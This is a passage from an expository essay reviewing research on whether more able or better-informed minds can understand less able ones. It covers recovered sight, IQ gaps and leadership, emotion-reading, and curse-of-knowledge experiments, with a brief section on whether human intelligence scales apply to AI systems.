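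Neither man saw as people do who have seen all their lives. Just as a blindfold imitates the first hours of blindness, these cases mostly describe the first months of sight, without a lifetime of practice. One patient had seen normally until he was fifteen and regained his sight 22 years later, but even he couldn't at first count his fingers by looking at them, and he said he was more afraid of walking than before the operation. But Sacks reports that the ophthalmologist Alberto Valvo saw a few patients take great joy in learning to see, and Gregory, in the encyclopedia entry *blindness, recovery from*, warns that not every case shows extreme difficulty. Early operations also disturbed the eye so much that patients couldn't have had a useful image until the eye healed.

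### Matching what is seen to what is felt

In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he gained it. Locke thought he would not. The question is partly whether people who gain a new sense can connect it with what they already know.

Researchers working with Project Prakash, which finds and treats curably blind children in India, tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of surgery. Each patient examined a toy block and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used only touch and 92% when they used only sight. When they had felt the block and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Three of them tried again later with new blocks and did much better, one after only five days and without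 any training.

Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the patients may not yet have seen the shapes well enough. A child might match two identical-looking blocks by a single corner without seeing the whole shape. If so, a failure to match seen shapes to felt ones would be evidence of poor sight rather than of a missing link between sight and touch.

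*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of two boys in Ethiopia who had been blind from birth. Four or five days after surgery, each boy was right nine times out of ten when matching shapes he had felt to shapes he saw. The researchers think such rapid success suggests that connections between touch and sight existed before the boys could see. But nobody had tested the boys in the first few days, so they could have learned quickly instead. An experiment with chicks gives the first explanation some support. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) describes chicks that were hatched in the dark and allowed to feel either smooth or bumpy objects. When they first saw light, the chicks that had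 felt smooth objects were more likely to approach a smooth-looking one.

On either explanation, the children didn't have to give up what they knew by touch. Within days they could use it to understand what they saw, because features such as a cube's corners can be both felt and seen. A new ability may not connect as easily with an old one when the two have no subject in common. Virgil had felt nothing he could compare with colour, and he was startled to find that spaghetti was white.

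Blindness may also leave lasting effects on people who gain sight. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports on people born with dense cataracts who were tested on average about fourteen years after surgery. Sounds still altered their brains' first response to things they saw, probably through connections formed while they were blind. They may therefore know what it is like to see after being blind, which could differ from what it is like to have always seen.

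### Forgetting what it was like to see

People who go blind, by contrast, have to remember an ability they have lost. John Hull lost his sight in his forties and described his life afterwards in *Touching the Rock*. Sacks reports that after only five years, Hull was unsure which way a familiar written character faced and had to trace it in the air with his fingers.

Hull wrote that for a blind person, people aren't there unless they speak, and that they come out of nothing and disappear again. Someone blind from birth might never think to mention this, because it would seem obvious. Hull had once been able to see, so he knew it would surprise sighted readers. People who have lived both with and without an ability may be more useful for explaining what each is like than for judging which is better.

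Hull's memory of seeing faded as he became better at living blind. If this is typical, a person who loses an ability is a poor judge of life with and without it, at first because they know only the shock of losing it, and later because their memory of having it has faded. But the Australian psychologist Zoltan Torey, blinded in an accident at 21, deliberately practised picturing things and kept vivid visual imagery for decades.

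### A colour outside the normal range

Gaining sight disrupted S.B.'s and Virgil's lives. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes five volunteers who gained a little extra perception without such disruption.

The human eye detects colour with three types of cell, called L, M and S cones, which respond most strongly to different parts of the spectrum. Any ordinary light that stimulates the M cones also stimulates at least one of the other types, because their ranges overlap. The researchers mapped the cones in a small patch of each volunteer's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed tiny pulses of laser light at the M cones alone. They estimate that the intended cones absorbed only a third of all the light absorbed by cones.

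The volunteers saw a blue-green square, about twice as wide as the full moon looks in the sky. The researchers named its colour "olo". Every volunteer had to add white to olo before it matched the purest blue-green light that people can normally see. When the researchers deliberately aimed at the wrong cones, the square appeared in the laser's ordinary colour.

The vision scientist John Barbur told Euronews (2025) that olo isn't a new colour, only a more saturated green, meaning one less diluted with white or grey. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), John Mollon agrees that it isn't a new hue, and suspects that people could get a similar effect by staring at the opposite colour before looking at blue-green. The volunteers called it "teal" or "green, a little blue". One of them was Ren Ng, a co-author, according to the BBC's *Scientists claim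 to have discovered 'new colour' no one has seen before*.

On any of these views, the volunteers had seen something most people never will, and they could presumably still enjoy a green field afterwards. This slightly supports Bostrom's claim that appreciating more needn't stop anyone from appreciating less. The support is only slight because olo extends a familiar scale and nobody has experienced it in daily life. Seeing olo may even have made ordinary colours seem a little duller. The volunteers always gave olo the top saturation rating of 4 but gave the purest ordinary blue-green an average of only 2.9, and they might have rated that colour higher if they had never seen olo.

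### Being unable to stop reading

Almost every literate adult has gained an ability that changed how something looks, and can no longer see a familiar word as mere shapes.

In 1935, the psychologist John Ridley Stroop showed that people who can read can't help reading words they are trying to ignore. His students took about 63 seconds on average to name the colours of a hundred printed squares. They took about 110 seconds to name the ink colours of a hundred colour words printed in the wrong colours, such as "red" in blue ink. The words slowed the students even though they knew the words were irrelevant, but wouldn't slow a child who can't read.

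Losing the ability to read doesn't restore the child's view either. In 2001 the Canadian novelist Howard Engel had a stroke that left him unable to read, although he could still write. His newspaper looked as if it were in a foreign script. A three-year-old would have no reason to think anything was wrong, but Engel knew he ought to be able to read it and calmly worked out that he must have had a stroke.

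Learning to read is a good model for some of what a more able mind might lose. An adult reader can accurately describe the situation of a child who can't read yet and predict that the child will name the color of a word's ink faster, but can't see the word as the child does by trying. The loss is also very narrow, since adults who can read still enjoy the pictures.

### Sesha Kittay and the philosophers

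Hardly anyone has experienced both high and low reasoning ability as an adult. The next best witness may be someone who has lived for decades with a person of much lower ability. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who has severe intellectual disabilities and cerebral palsy and doesn't speak. Kittay says Sesha is affectionate and loves music, including Beethoven.

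Kittay's descriptions are partly a reply to other philosophers. Jeff McMahan had written that people with the most profound cognitive impairments are incapable of deep personal relationships and aesthetic pleasures, among other things. He and Peter Singer compare these people's mental capacities with those of animals, and argue that being human can't by itself give someone a higher moral status than an animal with similar capacities. Kittay challenged both of them at a conference in New York in 2008, arguing that philosophers have a responsibility to know the people they use as examples and to recognise what they don't know about them.

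Singer and McMahan can reply that their argument is conditional. If Sesha has deep relationships and loves Beethoven, she isn't one of the people McMahan described, and the question about moral status still arises for anyone who is. That is logically fair, but McMahan also made a claim about what real people can enjoy, and it is hard to see how he could know this without spending time with them. A diagnosis of profound impairment doesn't settle it, because a person who can't speak or point will score at the bottom of most tests, however much they enjoy music.

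Over thousands of evenings, a parent can notice which recordings make her daughter smile and which leave her restless, which is evidence that tests don't capture. But people can also misjudge someone they are close to. In the early 1990s, many families came to believe that people with severe autism were typing fluent messages while a helper supported their hand. When researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers matched the helper's picture. Most of the helpers were sincere and did not know they were writing the messages themselves.

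One could check a claim about music in a similar way, by playing Sesha a favourite piece and an unfamiliar one and asking an observer wearing headphones to tell from her reactions which was which. Kittay might well pass this test, since Sesha needs no helper to smile at a recording. Passing would show that Sesha has preferences and that her mother can read them. But Kittay, though she has known her daughter for a very long time, has never been in her position, and passing wouldn't show how Beethoven sounds to Sesha or whether the two of them enjoy the same things in it.

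### What adults remember of childhood

Every adult was once a less able reasoner, but adults seem unable to judge a child's point of view simply by remembering how they used to think. The psychologist Jean Piaget poured a drink from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and asked young children whether the amount had changed. Most children under about six say that there is now more. Piaget had to discover this by experiment, and adults are usually surprised when they first hear of it, although nearly all of them must once have believed the same thing.

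People can forget almost immediately that they ever didn't know something. In 1994 Marjorie Taylor and colleagues taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, and many of the children then said they had known them for a long time. Learning the facts was enough to cause this mistake, since the children's intelligence hadn't changed in those few minutes.

Memories of later childhood aren't necessarily much better. Daniel Offer and colleagues interviewed 14-year-old boys in 1962 about their families, feelings and interests. The researchers asked 67 of them at age 48 to recall their answers. Overall, the men did no better than chance.

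The questions were about opinions and home life, and a man who misremembers how strict his parents were may still remember vividly what it was like to lie awake before a birthday. Nobody has a record to check that kind of memory against. But the findings count against Plato's philosopher, who relies on having experienced the simpler pleasures when young. Parents who understand their children well probably learned more from watching them than from having been children themselves.

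## Studies of people with different measured intelligence

An adult and a child differ in age and experience as well as reasoning ability. Two adults with very different IQs come closer to differing only in reasoning ability, although they often differ in schooling and interests too. According to a popular claim, two people can't really communicate if their IQs are more than 30 points apart.

Most patients can tell a doctor where they feel pain, which counts against the claim that people cannot communicate across an IQ gap of more than 30 points. If the claim were true, a doctor with an IQ of 130 could not communicate with the half of the population that scores below 100, and a doctor with an IQ of 145 could communicate with only about one person in six.

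### How a remark about child leaders became a general rule

Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied exceptionally bright children in the 1920s and 1930s, wrote that a child who leads other children must be more intelligent than they are, but not too much more. She thought children generally won't follow a leader whose IQ is more than about 30 points above theirs, though she said there were rare exceptions. She offered this as an observation and gave no figures to support it.

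One exception was an eleven-year-old with an IQ close to 180, who ran for class president at a high school where his classmates were about sixteen. A rival's supporter said they didn't want a president in knee pants. The boy pointed to the portrait of George Washington on the wall and reminded them that Washington had worn knee pants too. He won by a large majority.

It probably helped that his classmates were older. In those days a child's IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so the boy was much further ahead of other eleven-year-olds than of sixteen-year-olds. A 30-point gap between two ten-year-olds meant a difference of three years in mental development. It can't mean that between two adults on a modern test, which compares people with others their own age. Even if Hollingworth was right about schoolchildren, her figure doesn't apply to adults.

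The general claim seems to have begun with Grady Towers, who belonged to several high-IQ societies and wrote for the journal of one of them. In *The Outsiders*, Towers (1987) inferred from Hollingworth's remark that there is a "communication range" beyond which genuine communication becomes impossible, though he admitted that she never says this explicitly. He also quoted her as writing that observation "shows" the pattern, when she had written "suggests", and he left out the sentence about exceptions.

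The blogger Neuroskeptic traced this history in *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* and found no data behind the claim. Children may refuse to follow a classmate they understand, so a limit on leadership doesn't imply a limit on communication.

Hollingworth's other observations also count against Towers's rule. She thought most children with IQs between 130 and 150 got on fairly easily with others, partly because bright children tended to live near each other and attend the same schools. But a child with an IQ of 150 was still getting on with people outside the supposed range, unless nearly everyone around them scored above 120.

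She did think much larger gaps caused trouble. She described people with IQs of 170 and above as "too intelligent to be understood by the general run of persons" they met. One six-year-old with an IQ of 187 used words that his playmates didn't know. He wanted to organise their play into long, complicated games that they couldn't follow, and he didn't enjoy tossing a ball around or running about shouting, as they did.

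Another boy, aged seven with an IQ of 178, took his favourite books to school to show his classmates. They threw the books on the floor and pulled his hair, and he came home weeping that they didn't know what was good. He had failed to predict that less able children wouldn't enjoy what he enjoyed. But he had been at school for only about four weeks, so he may have lacked experience of other children more than the ability to understand them.

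Hollingworth discussed the play of six young children with IQs above 180, five of whom had obvious difficulties. The sixth went to a private school where a number of pupils scored above 140, which suggests that the difficulties depended on a child's companions as well as on the child. This evidence comes from a few cases chosen by one observer.

Towers's statistics came from the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of people who had scored very high on intelligence tests as children. Towers estimated that 45% of the men who did best on a difficult verbal test had some psychological or social maladjustment, compared with 13% of those who did worst. Terman's categories covered problems such as anxiety and feelings of inferiority, which don't necessarily prevent people from communicating. Towers blamed isolation from intellectual peers, but his figures don't measure how isolated the men were.

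### Simonton's model of intelligence and influence

In 1985, the psychologist Dean Simonton gave a more careful account of how a leader could be too clever for a group. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, describes four models, each adding to the one before. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the steps in more detail.

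Suppose people follow whoever is best at solving problems. A person's influence then depends on what share of the group is less intelligent than they are. More intelligence always helps in this model, but each extra IQ point helps less because it moves a person past fewer people.

Simonton also assumed that people have to understand their leader, and that they can understand someone up to one standard deviation (16 IQ points) above them but no further. A leader's possible followers are then the people who score lower by no more than 16 points. This group is largest when the leader's IQ is 108, because more people score between 92 and 108 than in any other 16-point range.

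A leader also has to worry about anyone clever enough to find fault with the leader's ideas. Simonton therefore subtracted the share of the group that scores higher than the leader. Write z for the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and Φ(z) for the share of the group that scores below the leader. Then

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who score lower but can understand the leader, and the second is the share who can criticise. The result is highest when z = 0.5 + ln 2 (about 1.2), which corresponds to an IQ of about 119 in an average group.

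| Leader's IQ | Can understand the leader | Can criticise the leader | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 124 | 24% | 7% | 17 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

Finally, Simonton accounted for differences in average IQ between groups. If a group's average IQ is 110, the best IQ for its leader rises to about 129. The ideal gap between the leader and the group's average also depends on what the group wants. It is about 8 points if people mainly want their social and emotional needs met, and up to about 20 if they mainly want problems solved.

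The 16-point limit on understanding is a crude assumption, because understanding does not end abruptly at a difference of 17 points. The limit is also only about half of Towers's range, so anyone who cites the model in support of the 30-point rule has to explain why the two numbers differ.

The model also assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that leaders might avoid simplifying because simple explanations could sound condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to everyone else. But they say that if leaders could simplify in a way that everybody accepted, the limit on understanding would stop mattering and more intelligence would always help.

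So the peak depends partly on leaders failing to adapt to their listeners. The model doesn't account for a leader who understands less able listeners well enough that they could tell which step of an argument would lose them and explain it differently.

### How colleagues rated clever managers

To test the model, Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers, most of them in seven multinational companies. On average, nearly eight subordinates, peers and bosses rated each manager anonymously. The companies chose the raters so that managers couldn't pick their friends. The managers took a personality test, and some also took a 12-minute intelligence test. Only 171 managers had complete data, including IQ.

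The researchers looked at ten styles associated with good leadership, such as inspiring others and forming a strategy. For eight of the ten, ratings rose with the manager's IQ, peaked at an IQ of around 120 on average, and then fell. The researchers did not find that managers with very low or very high IQs scored worst on styles associated with bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, although they had expected this too.

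The evidence for the fall in ratings is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The managers' average IQ was 111 and their scores were roughly bell-shaped, so only about 10 of the 171 would have scored above 128. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line also added only about 3 percentage points, on average, to the share of variation in ratings that the statistical model explained.

The observed peak was close to the predicted one, but this is only limited support for the theory because the prediction depended on an untested assumption. The researchers assumed that the managers' groups had an average IQ of 106, without testing them, and added 18 points (1.2 standard deviations) to predict a peak at 124. If the true average was 102, the theory predicts the observed peak of 120 exactly, but if it was 110, the prediction is 8 points too high.

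The researchers also seem to have found the theory after seeing the data. Antonakis told EHS Today that he nearly fell off his chair when he saw that a theory from 1985 had predicted the pattern almost exactly. The match is still some evidence for the theory, since Simonton couldn't have adjusted his model to fit their data, but the researchers might have overlooked other theories that fit equally well.

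More importantly, the study measured what colleagues thought of their managers. It did not test whether the colleagues understood what the managers said, or whether the managers knew what their colleagues were thinking. People may give a manager a low rating because they find the manager cold, even if they understand everything the manager says.

The sample may also have influenced the curve. Very intelligent managers who are good with people may soon get promoted out of middle management, which would leave behind the very intelligent managers who are not good with people. Antonakis and colleagues expect the best IQ to be higher among chief executives, who have to concentrate more on solving problems.

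Ratings can also differ from performance. Antonakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of US presidents and historians' ratings of how well they governed. Yet the brightest presidents tended to win elections by the narrowest margins. Going by these figures, voters valued intelligence less than historians did.

In Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders*, the psychologist Paul Sackett, who wasn't involved in the study, thinks researchers should find out what high-IQ leaders do that makes their followers rate them lower. Antonakis suggests that such leaders should use their intelligence to invent vivid metaphors, as Barack Obama did. If that works, the lower ratings reflect how clever managers talk rather than a fixed limit on what their colleagues can understand.

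### Whether intelligent people are better at reading others

Studies of how well people understand those less able than themselves need to test the more able person. The closest research tests whether people with higher IQs are better at telling what others think or feel. On average they are, but only slightly.

In the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, people look at photographs of only a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes that person's state of mind. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 results from 3,583 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and performance on the test. The test's designers had thought it had little to do with general intelligence. Tests of verbal ability and non-verbal reasoning predicted performance about equally well.

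A correlation of 0.24 means that intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone with an IQ of 130 does better than 98% of people on an intelligence test, but would be expected to do better than only about 68% on the Eyes Test.

Part of the link between intelligence and scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test may come from vocabulary, since people who don't know what "aghast" means can't tell when it is the right answer. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* reports correlations between scores and vocabulary of 0.49 and 0.62 in two studies, after allowing for measurement error. This would help explain why good readers do well on the test, but not why non-verbal reasoning predicts scores equally well.

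Other tests of reading people give similar results. Baker and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 36 studies, which found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and how well people judged the emotions, intentions or thoughts that actors portrayed. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2019) is a larger review that covers recognizing emotions from non-verbal cues. The website Clearer Thinking gives its average correlation as 0.19, from 471 results. Clearer Thinking's own study of emotions in faces found higher correlations, 0.41 with verbal IQ and 0.36 with numerical IQ.

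These results make it unlikely that higher intelligence generally makes people worse at reading others. They can't rule out a decline among the very highest scorers, because so few people score that high that a decline among them would barely affect the overall correlation.

Recognising fear in someone's eyes is also easier in one respect than understanding a less able person's reasoning, because everybody has been afraid, whatever their IQ. A person who has always found fractions easy may see at once that a colleague is embarrassed, but not know which part of the calculation the colleague found hard.

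Neither these analyses nor any well-known study directly compares how well high scorers judge low scorers with how well they judge each other. Researchers could test this by filming pairs of people, some with similar IQs and some with different IQs, as they solve a problem together. Afterwards each person would watch the film, say what they had been thinking at certain moments, and guess what their partner had been thinking. If high scorers guessed each other's thoughts well but low scorers' thoughts badly, that would be evidence that a gap in intelligence limits how well the smarter person understands the less able one. The low scorers' guesses would also test how well they understand high scorers.

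### When two minds differ but neither is abler

Two people may also misunderstand each other because they are different, even if neither is more able. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued this about autism in 2012. Psychologists had usually attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. Milton pointed out that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, and called this two-way failure the "double empathy problem".

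Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with 72 adults in nine chains of eight. A researcher told a story to the first person in each chain, who repeated it to the second, and so on. Chains of autistic people passed on the story about as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost details faster.

If autistic people simply communicated less well, the all-autistic chains should have done worst. But there were only three chains of each kind, so one forgetful person could have changed the results a lot.

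In 2025 Crompton and colleagues published a much larger test, with 311 people. This time the mixed chains passed on the story as well as the others, though people still tended to prefer interacting with others like themselves. There was again no sign that autistic people are worse at passing on information, but the result undermines the earlier evidence that mixing the groups loses information. The findings suggest that mismatch may affect how much people enjoy a conversation more than how much they learn from it.

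Retelling a story is also a limited test of empathy, because someone can repeat every detail without knowing how the teller feels.

Autistic people have IQs across the whole range, and an autistic and a non-autistic person with the same IQ may still misread each other. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) say that people who fit the stereotype of the autistic "savant", with one extraordinary talent alongside serious difficulties, have an atypical pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They add that many highly intelligent autistic people don't fit the stereotype at all.

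Crompton's experiments therefore can't show what happens when one mind is abler than another. But they suggest that failures people blame on IQ could also be explained by differences in knowledge or interests. Hollingworth's six-year-old and his playmates knew different words and wanted different games. Two adults with identical IQs might have just as little to say to each other if one cared only about opera and the other only about motor racing.

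The same kind of experiment could help separate the two explanations by comparing story chains of high scorers, low scorers, or a mix of both. If ability is what matters, the high scorers should do best and the mixed chains should fall in between. If mismatch is what matters, the mixed chains should do worst.

### Whether the scale extends to machines

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single scale of intelligence, although people who imagine an AI system with an IQ of 200 usually place it far above themselves on one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two equally reasonable scoring methods could rank the same two minds in opposite orders.

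They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which works like ours, from "strange" intelligence, which combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns we aren't used to. They expect AI to be strange. In one of their examples, someone alters a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program labels it as something else entirely. Later research found that such mistakes, which look stupid to us, may come partly from the program responding consistently to patterns in the image that humans can't see.

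Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such a score is meaningful in humans only because it goes along with other human abilities, and that these connections may not hold in a machine. They also argue that sceptics can't infer from one absurd mistake that a system is unintelligent in general.

Their suggestion that intellectual skills are poorly correlated in humans too seems weaker. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better on others, which is why an IQ score is informative about a person. But the argument about machines doesn't depend on how human skills correlate. Even if a single number described human intellectual ability perfectly, we would still need evidence that it described a system built in a completely different way.

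A bigger difficulty for Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that the choice of scoring method matters only while each mind is better than the other at something. An AI system that outdid humans at every task would score higher under any method. They think this is unlikely as long as machines are built so differently from us. Some of the weaknesses they mention, such as trouble with counting, come from a discussion of earlier chatbots, and such weaknesses may not last. Still, even if a system beat humans at everything, its higher rank wouldn't show how many IQ points separated us, or whether a 30-point gap would matter.

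Simonton's model shows how extending the human scale can mislead. The model assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, so almost nobody in an average group could understand anything said by a leader with an IQ of 200. But a language model will rewrite an explanation for a ten-year-old whenever someone asks. Whether the new explanation suits the child depends on how well the system predicts what the child will find hard.

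The ability to understand other minds may vary separately from other abilities. In humans, intelligence is only weakly related to how well people read others' feelings, and nobody has shown that the same relationship holds in machines. A system could be better than any mathematician at proving theorems but worse than an ordinary teacher at seeing why a pupil is stuck, or the reverse.

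## Experiments in which informed people judge uninformed people

Experimenters can't temporarily raise the intelligence of half a group to see whether that half gets worse at understanding the rest, but they can give a randomly chosen half a piece of information. The two halves should be alike in intelligence, age, schooling and interests, so if the informed half judges uninformed people differently, the information is almost certainly the cause. Studies of clever managers can't separate causes in this way.

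Such an experiment creates only a small gap, because the informed people know one extra thing and reason no better than before. A strong chess player's advantage over a beginner is much more than one fact. Still, if one fact is enough to distort people's understanding of those who know less, then when a clever teacher's students can't follow, the cause may be the teacher's knowledge of the subject rather than the teacher's intelligence.

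### Guessing what other people expected

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave the probability of each of four outcomes. Some read only the description. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened, but Fischhoff had made up three of the four endings.

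In one group of students, those who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher average probability than people who weren't, by a mean of about 11 percentage points. Giving a higher probability isn't necessarily a mistake, since learning who won a war can teach you something about the two armies.

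In the third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 other students to guess what probabilities students who did not know the ending had chosen. Knowing the ending was no reason to answer this question differently. Yet students who had read that the Gurkhas won guessed that the uninformed students had given the Gurkhas a 43% chance, while students who had read no ending guessed 25%. Over all the events, knowing an ending changed these guesses about uninformed students by an average of 8.7 points, about four-fifths of the 10.8 points by which it had changed students' own probabilities in the first experiment.

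The invented endings caused as much error as the true ones. So the error comes from what a person believes, whether or not it is true. An expert who is wrong about something could misjudge beginners in the same way.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work. The successful one, from 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students had to answer as if they didn't know the ending. It had 890 participants and found a fairly large average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The effect is probably real, but less dependable than you would expect of such a well-known finding.

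### Trading on other people's ignorance

Economists had usually assumed that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed one will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested this assumption with money at stake. They coined the term *curse of knowledge* for the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or can work out.

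Fifty-one business students read reports on eight real companies and forecast each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They traded certificates that paid out the first group's average forecast. To make money, they had to ignore the actual earnings and estimate what the first group had forecast.

Camerer and colleagues measured how far the traders failed to do this with a number w:

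guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's forecast

If the first group forecast $3.00, the company earned $4.00, and a trader guesses that the first group forecast $3.50, then w is 0.5. A trader who ignores the actual earnings has a w of 0, and one who thinks the whole first group foresaw them has a w of 1.

Prices settled between these extremes. The researchers also had 32 students make the same guesses without trading, and paid them a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. These students were about twice as biased as the traders. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, but they did no better than the rest.

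The researchers recruited the informed and uninformed groups separately instead of assigning people at random, which weakens the comparison. But they also asked 31 students to guess the uninformed group's forecasts without seeing the actual earnings, and those guesses showed no consistent bias. People could therefore predict the uninformed group's forecasts well enough when they knew no more than that group did.

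Trading seems to have helped because the less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. They also had a fair idea of how they ranked against the others, so part of the improvement came from people with better judgment influencing the price.

### Tunes, telephones and a violin

The best-known demonstration comes from a Stanford dissertation by Newton (1990), *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*. One person tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and another tried to name it. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2021), the tappers predicted that listeners would name half the songs correctly, but listeners named only 3 out of 120.

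The tappers were hearing the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. The error was large, but those two figures don't show how much of it came from knowing the song. People might overestimate how easy it is to recognise any song from its rhythm. Separating the two causes requires comparing the tappers' predictions with those of people who hear the same taps but don't know the title.

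Pamela Hinds (1999) studied knowledge that takes longer to acquire. She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for tasks on a mobile phone, which few people owned at the time. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Experts may differ from beginners in other ways, such as being quicker with gadgets in general, so in a second study Hinds controlled how much experience people got. Those with more experience again made worse predictions.

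The error can also be much smaller. Birch and Bloom (2007) told Yale students about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise then moves the violin and rearranges the containers. The students estimated where Vicki would look first. Those who knew that the violin was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been, gave a 34% chance that she would look there, compared with 23% among students who knew only that Denise had moved it. Knowing the violin's location made little difference when it was in a less plausible place.

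Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated Birch and Bloom's test in seven experiments with large samples. They couldn't reliably reproduce the result and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size originally reported.

Knowing a song misleads people much more than knowing where a violin is. The tasks differ in many ways, so any explanation is partly a guess, but the reason may be that a student can easily say what Vicki doesn't know and then reason without it. A tapper also knows that the listener hasn't been given the title, but this doesn't make the taps sound like mere knocks to the tapper. The adult in the game of noughts and crosses is probably more like the tapper, since the fork is part of how the board looks to the adult.

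### Why the knowledge gets in the way

One explanation is that people start from what they know and fail to set it aside fully when they think about somebody else. Another is that when an answer comes to them easily, they take this as a sign that it is obvious. A teacher who has explained fractions a hundred times finds the explanation easy to give, and concludes that fractions are easy.

Birch and colleagues (2017) separated these explanations by showing students some questions in advance without the answers. Those students later gave higher estimates of how many of their peers would know the answers than students seeing the questions for the first time did. They had no answers to set aside, so familiarity alone can cause the error. People may still have trouble setting knowledge aside, and the violin result, as far as it holds up, fits that explanation better, because the students in that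 experiment hadn't practised anything.

Fischhoff preferred a third explanation, that people absorb the outcome into their whole picture of the event. Students who read that the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought this mattered much less. If this is right, people who try to ignore the outcome would also have to undo everything it changed in their picture of the event.

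In one experiment from *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students estimated over three rounds what share of other students would know the answer to each trivia question. They saw the correct answers to a random half of the questions before estimating. Their average estimate was almost exactly right when they hadn't seen the answers, but when they had, it was roughly 6 percentage points too high in the first round and 10 in the third.

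But seeing the answers also made the students better at telling hard questions from easy ones, presumably because an obscure answer suggests a hard question. So knowing a subject can make people, including teachers, worse at judging how much beginners know but better at judging which parts beginners will find hardest.

Repetition weakened this second skill. In another experiment the students saw every answer, and over three rounds the correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. At first, students could judge a question's difficulty by whether they had known the answer themselves, but after three rounds they knew nearly all the answers.

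In their last experiment, with 352 students, Tullis and Feder had some estimate each question's difficulty without first answering it. These students relied less on their own knowledge, but they were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder concluded that people mainly lack good evidence about what others know, and have nothing better to use in place of their own experience. They say they can't tell from their experiments why people overestimate others' knowledge overall.

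An older experiment supports the idea that people's own struggles with a problem help them judge how hard it is for others. Kelley and Jacoby (1996) asked people how hard various anagrams would be for others. People who solved an anagram themselves could go by how long it took them. People who saw the solution next to the anagram had to rely on theories about what makes anagrams hard, and they ranked the anagrams' difficulty less accurately. A mind that solved every anagram instantly couldn't go by its own solving times either, and would need some other way to find out which ones people find hard.

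### Students who saw other people's answers

Kruger and Dunning (1999) are famous for reporting that unskilled people don't realise how unskilled they are. Their third study also tested what happens when skilled people see how others perform. They gave 84 Cornell students a grammar test and asked each student how their score compared with everyone else's. The top quarter were at the 89th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 70th. They knew roughly how many questions they had got right but wrongly expected the other students to have done nearly as well.

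Some weeks later, the researchers invited the top and bottom quarters back to mark five tests by other students, chosen to represent the range of scores. They then showed everyone their own test again and asked for a new estimate. The top scorers raised their estimate to about the 80th percentile, which corrected roughly half of their error. The bottom scorers, who were actually at about the 10th percentile, had put themselves at about the 60th and didn't lower their estimate.

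The bottom scorers were also worse at marking the tests, so they may not have recognised that the other students' answers were better than theirs. By contrast, the nine-year-olds in Siegler and Crowley's study recognised that a fork was a smart move before they used forks themselves. This may have been easier to recognise because a fork soon wins the game, whereas nothing happens to show that a sentence is grammatical.

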